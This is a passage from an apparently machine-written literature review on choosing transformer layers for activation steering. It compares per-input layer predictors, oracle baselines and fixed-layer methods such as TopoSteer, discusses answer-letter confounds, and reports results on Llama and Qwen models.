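To check whether the oracle had simply benefited from having thousands of sets to choose from, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered each question with the layers that the oracle had chosen for other questions with the same matching answer. A question's own layers did better on average for every trait in both models. But the borrowed layers could not have done better, because the oracle had already tried them on that question and found nothing better than its own choice. The test therefore measures only the size of the difference. Repeating the identical computation changed the single best layer on only 3% of questions, which rules out numerical noise, but neither check tests whether the difference would survive a change of wording.

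In Llama, the predictor beat the fixed set by 6.2 points, and borrowing layers from a random question with the same answer achieved 4.9 of those points. The answer seems to matter a great deal. For the trait of wanting to have an impact on the world, layers borrowed from a question with the same answer gave a lift of 30.0 points in Llama, compared with 13.0 for layers from a question with the opposite answer.

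Nelwan and Wicaksono suggest that the steering vector partly pushes the model towards the word "Yes" itself. When the fixed set made correct "No" answers less likely in Llama, it made correct "Yes" answers 10 to 19 points more likely. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) point out that the difference between the two words cancels out of the average if half of the matching answers are "Yes" and half are "No". If the vector still favours "Yes" even with this balance, something else must be the cause, perhaps how later layers respond to the vector.

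The predictor could use this without any other information about the question. A simple classifier given the same prompt features predicted whether the matching answer was "Yes" or "No" with an AUROC of at least 0.949 for every trait. The layer predictor may therefore have learned to use one group of layers for "Yes" questions and another for "No" questions. The predictor of Gadgil and colleagues may similarly have learned to choose layers by answer letter, given the biases that *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found.

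A useful baseline would have two fixed sets of layers, one for each answer, and use the classifier to select between them. If this baseline did as well as the predictor, the best layers would still depend on the input, but only through one bit of information about it.

Much of the benefit also comes from avoiding damage. Over 2,400 test runs, steering at the oracle's three layers corrected 233 wrong answers, while steering at the fixed set corrected 223 but also made 96 right answers wrong. The oracle never makes a right answer wrong, because it can always choose layers where steering leaves the answer unchanged. A method that kept the layers fixed and decided only whether to steer could, in principle, prevent the same damage.

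Steering fails on some inputs whichever layer is chosen, at least at the strengths tested. The model strongly favoured the wrong answer on 206 questions, and none of the methods, including the oracle, changed its answer on 155 of them.

### Where a push works and where the model decides

The best steering layer can differ reliably between inputs even when the model computes the behaviour at the same layer. A vector added at layer 12 can affect a decision that the model makes at layer 20, but how well it works depends on how the layers in between change it. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers partly cancel one another's updates, by amounts that vary between tokens. If layers 13 to 15 cancel most of the added vector on one prompt and little of it on another, the best steering layer could be 16 on the first and 12 on the second, although the model makes the decision at layer 20 on both.

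*Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a layer where linear probes worked about as well as anywhere in the model. The probes could detect the change at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers and didn't affect the model's behaviour. When the steering covered a range of layers, the effect lasted until the output.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also found that the best layers for reading and steering differ. Across three models that handle several kinds of input, the best layer for a probe ranged in relative depth from 0.29 to 1.00, while the best layer for steering always fell between 0.48 and 0.74. The researchers tried to predict the best steering layer with a rule requiring that a probe could already read the information there and that enough layers remained for steering to take effect. For one model, the rule gave layer 10, but steering worked best at layer 19.

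*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used features from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but got better results by adding them at layer 33. The paper suggests that this gave the remaining layers more opportunity to process the change. It also acknowledges that choosing layer 33 because its results looked better could bias the findings.

Similarly, the layers where tracing locates a fact differ from those where editing it works best. Gadgil et al. and Nelwan and Wicaksono measured only the effects of steering, so their results can't show whether the layers that produce the answer also change when the best steering layer does.

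### Finding better fixed layers

Other researchers steer at the same layers for every input and look for better ways to choose those layers. In this view, a steering vector may fail because the developer chose a poor layer for that behaviour, even though a good fixed layer exists.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 behaviours, such as apathy and framing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The best layer for steering depended on the behaviour. To find it with fewer trials, they compared the model's states under prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts that discouraged it. Five pairs of prompts and 100 questions gave 500 difference vectors at each layer. A layer's alignment is the average cosine similarity between these vectors.

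Steering tended to work well at layers with high alignment. When the search was restricted to the 15 best-aligned layers, getting within 5% of the best result took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7, and the final result was almost unchanged on average. However, the restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

Robertson and colleagues also measured how much the direction of a behaviour changes between questions. They call this its granularity:

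G = (average similarity within a question) / (average similarity over all pairs)

If the difference vectors for one question have an average similarity of 0.8, but the average over all pairs is only 0.4, then G = 2. Different prompts give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Behaviours with higher granularity tended to need more trials and reach a lower best score. No single vector can fit all such inputs well, and moving it to another layer wouldn't necessarily help. This is consistent with the large gains from Learn to Steer, which changes the vector for each input.

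Nguyen and colleagues developed TopoSteer to choose layers without steering trials. At each layer, the method puts all coordinates on a common scale, then takes the difference between the states for the two answers to each question. It treats these differences as points and connects them with the shortest possible network of straight lines between points. The layer's score is the total length of that network. TopoSteer picks the layers with the highest scores, so it favours layers where the differences are spread out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this score can rank layers in the opposite order from one based on how well the two groups of answers separate. The proof doesn't explain why more spread should make steering work better, so the support for the method is empirical.

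They tested two versions on the same six traits as Nelwan and Wicaksono, using five Llama and Qwen models and sets of one, two or three layers. The standard version beat LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 comparisons, lost in seven and tied in one. A version that ignores the lengths of the difference vectors won ten, lost four and tied one. In some models, the choice of layers hardly mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the average probability of the matching answer was 85.2% without steering and between 85.0% and 86.1% with every method of choosing layers, including random choice.

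For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator picked layers 21 to 23, which gave the matching answer a probability of 52%. The version of TopoSteer that ignores length picked layers 33 to 35 and reached 85%. Someone who had tried only layers 21 to 23 could easily have concluded that this behaviour needs different layers for different inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the standard version of TopoSteer with Nelwan and Wicaksono's predictor. Averaged over the five models and three set sizes, the predictor reached 81.25%, and TopoSteer reached 78.90% in about half the running time. But the version of TopoSteer that ignores length, which they left out of this comparison, averages 81.50% on the same tests. On average, then, fixed layers can match layers chosen separately for each input. That average depends heavily on Qwen2.5-3B, where the fixed layers led by 76.4% to 68.6%. The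 predictor was 0.9 to 3.5 points better in each of the other four models. Picking this version of TopoSteer after seeing the scores also gives it an unfair advantage, for the same reason that an oracle's choice of layer looks better than it is.
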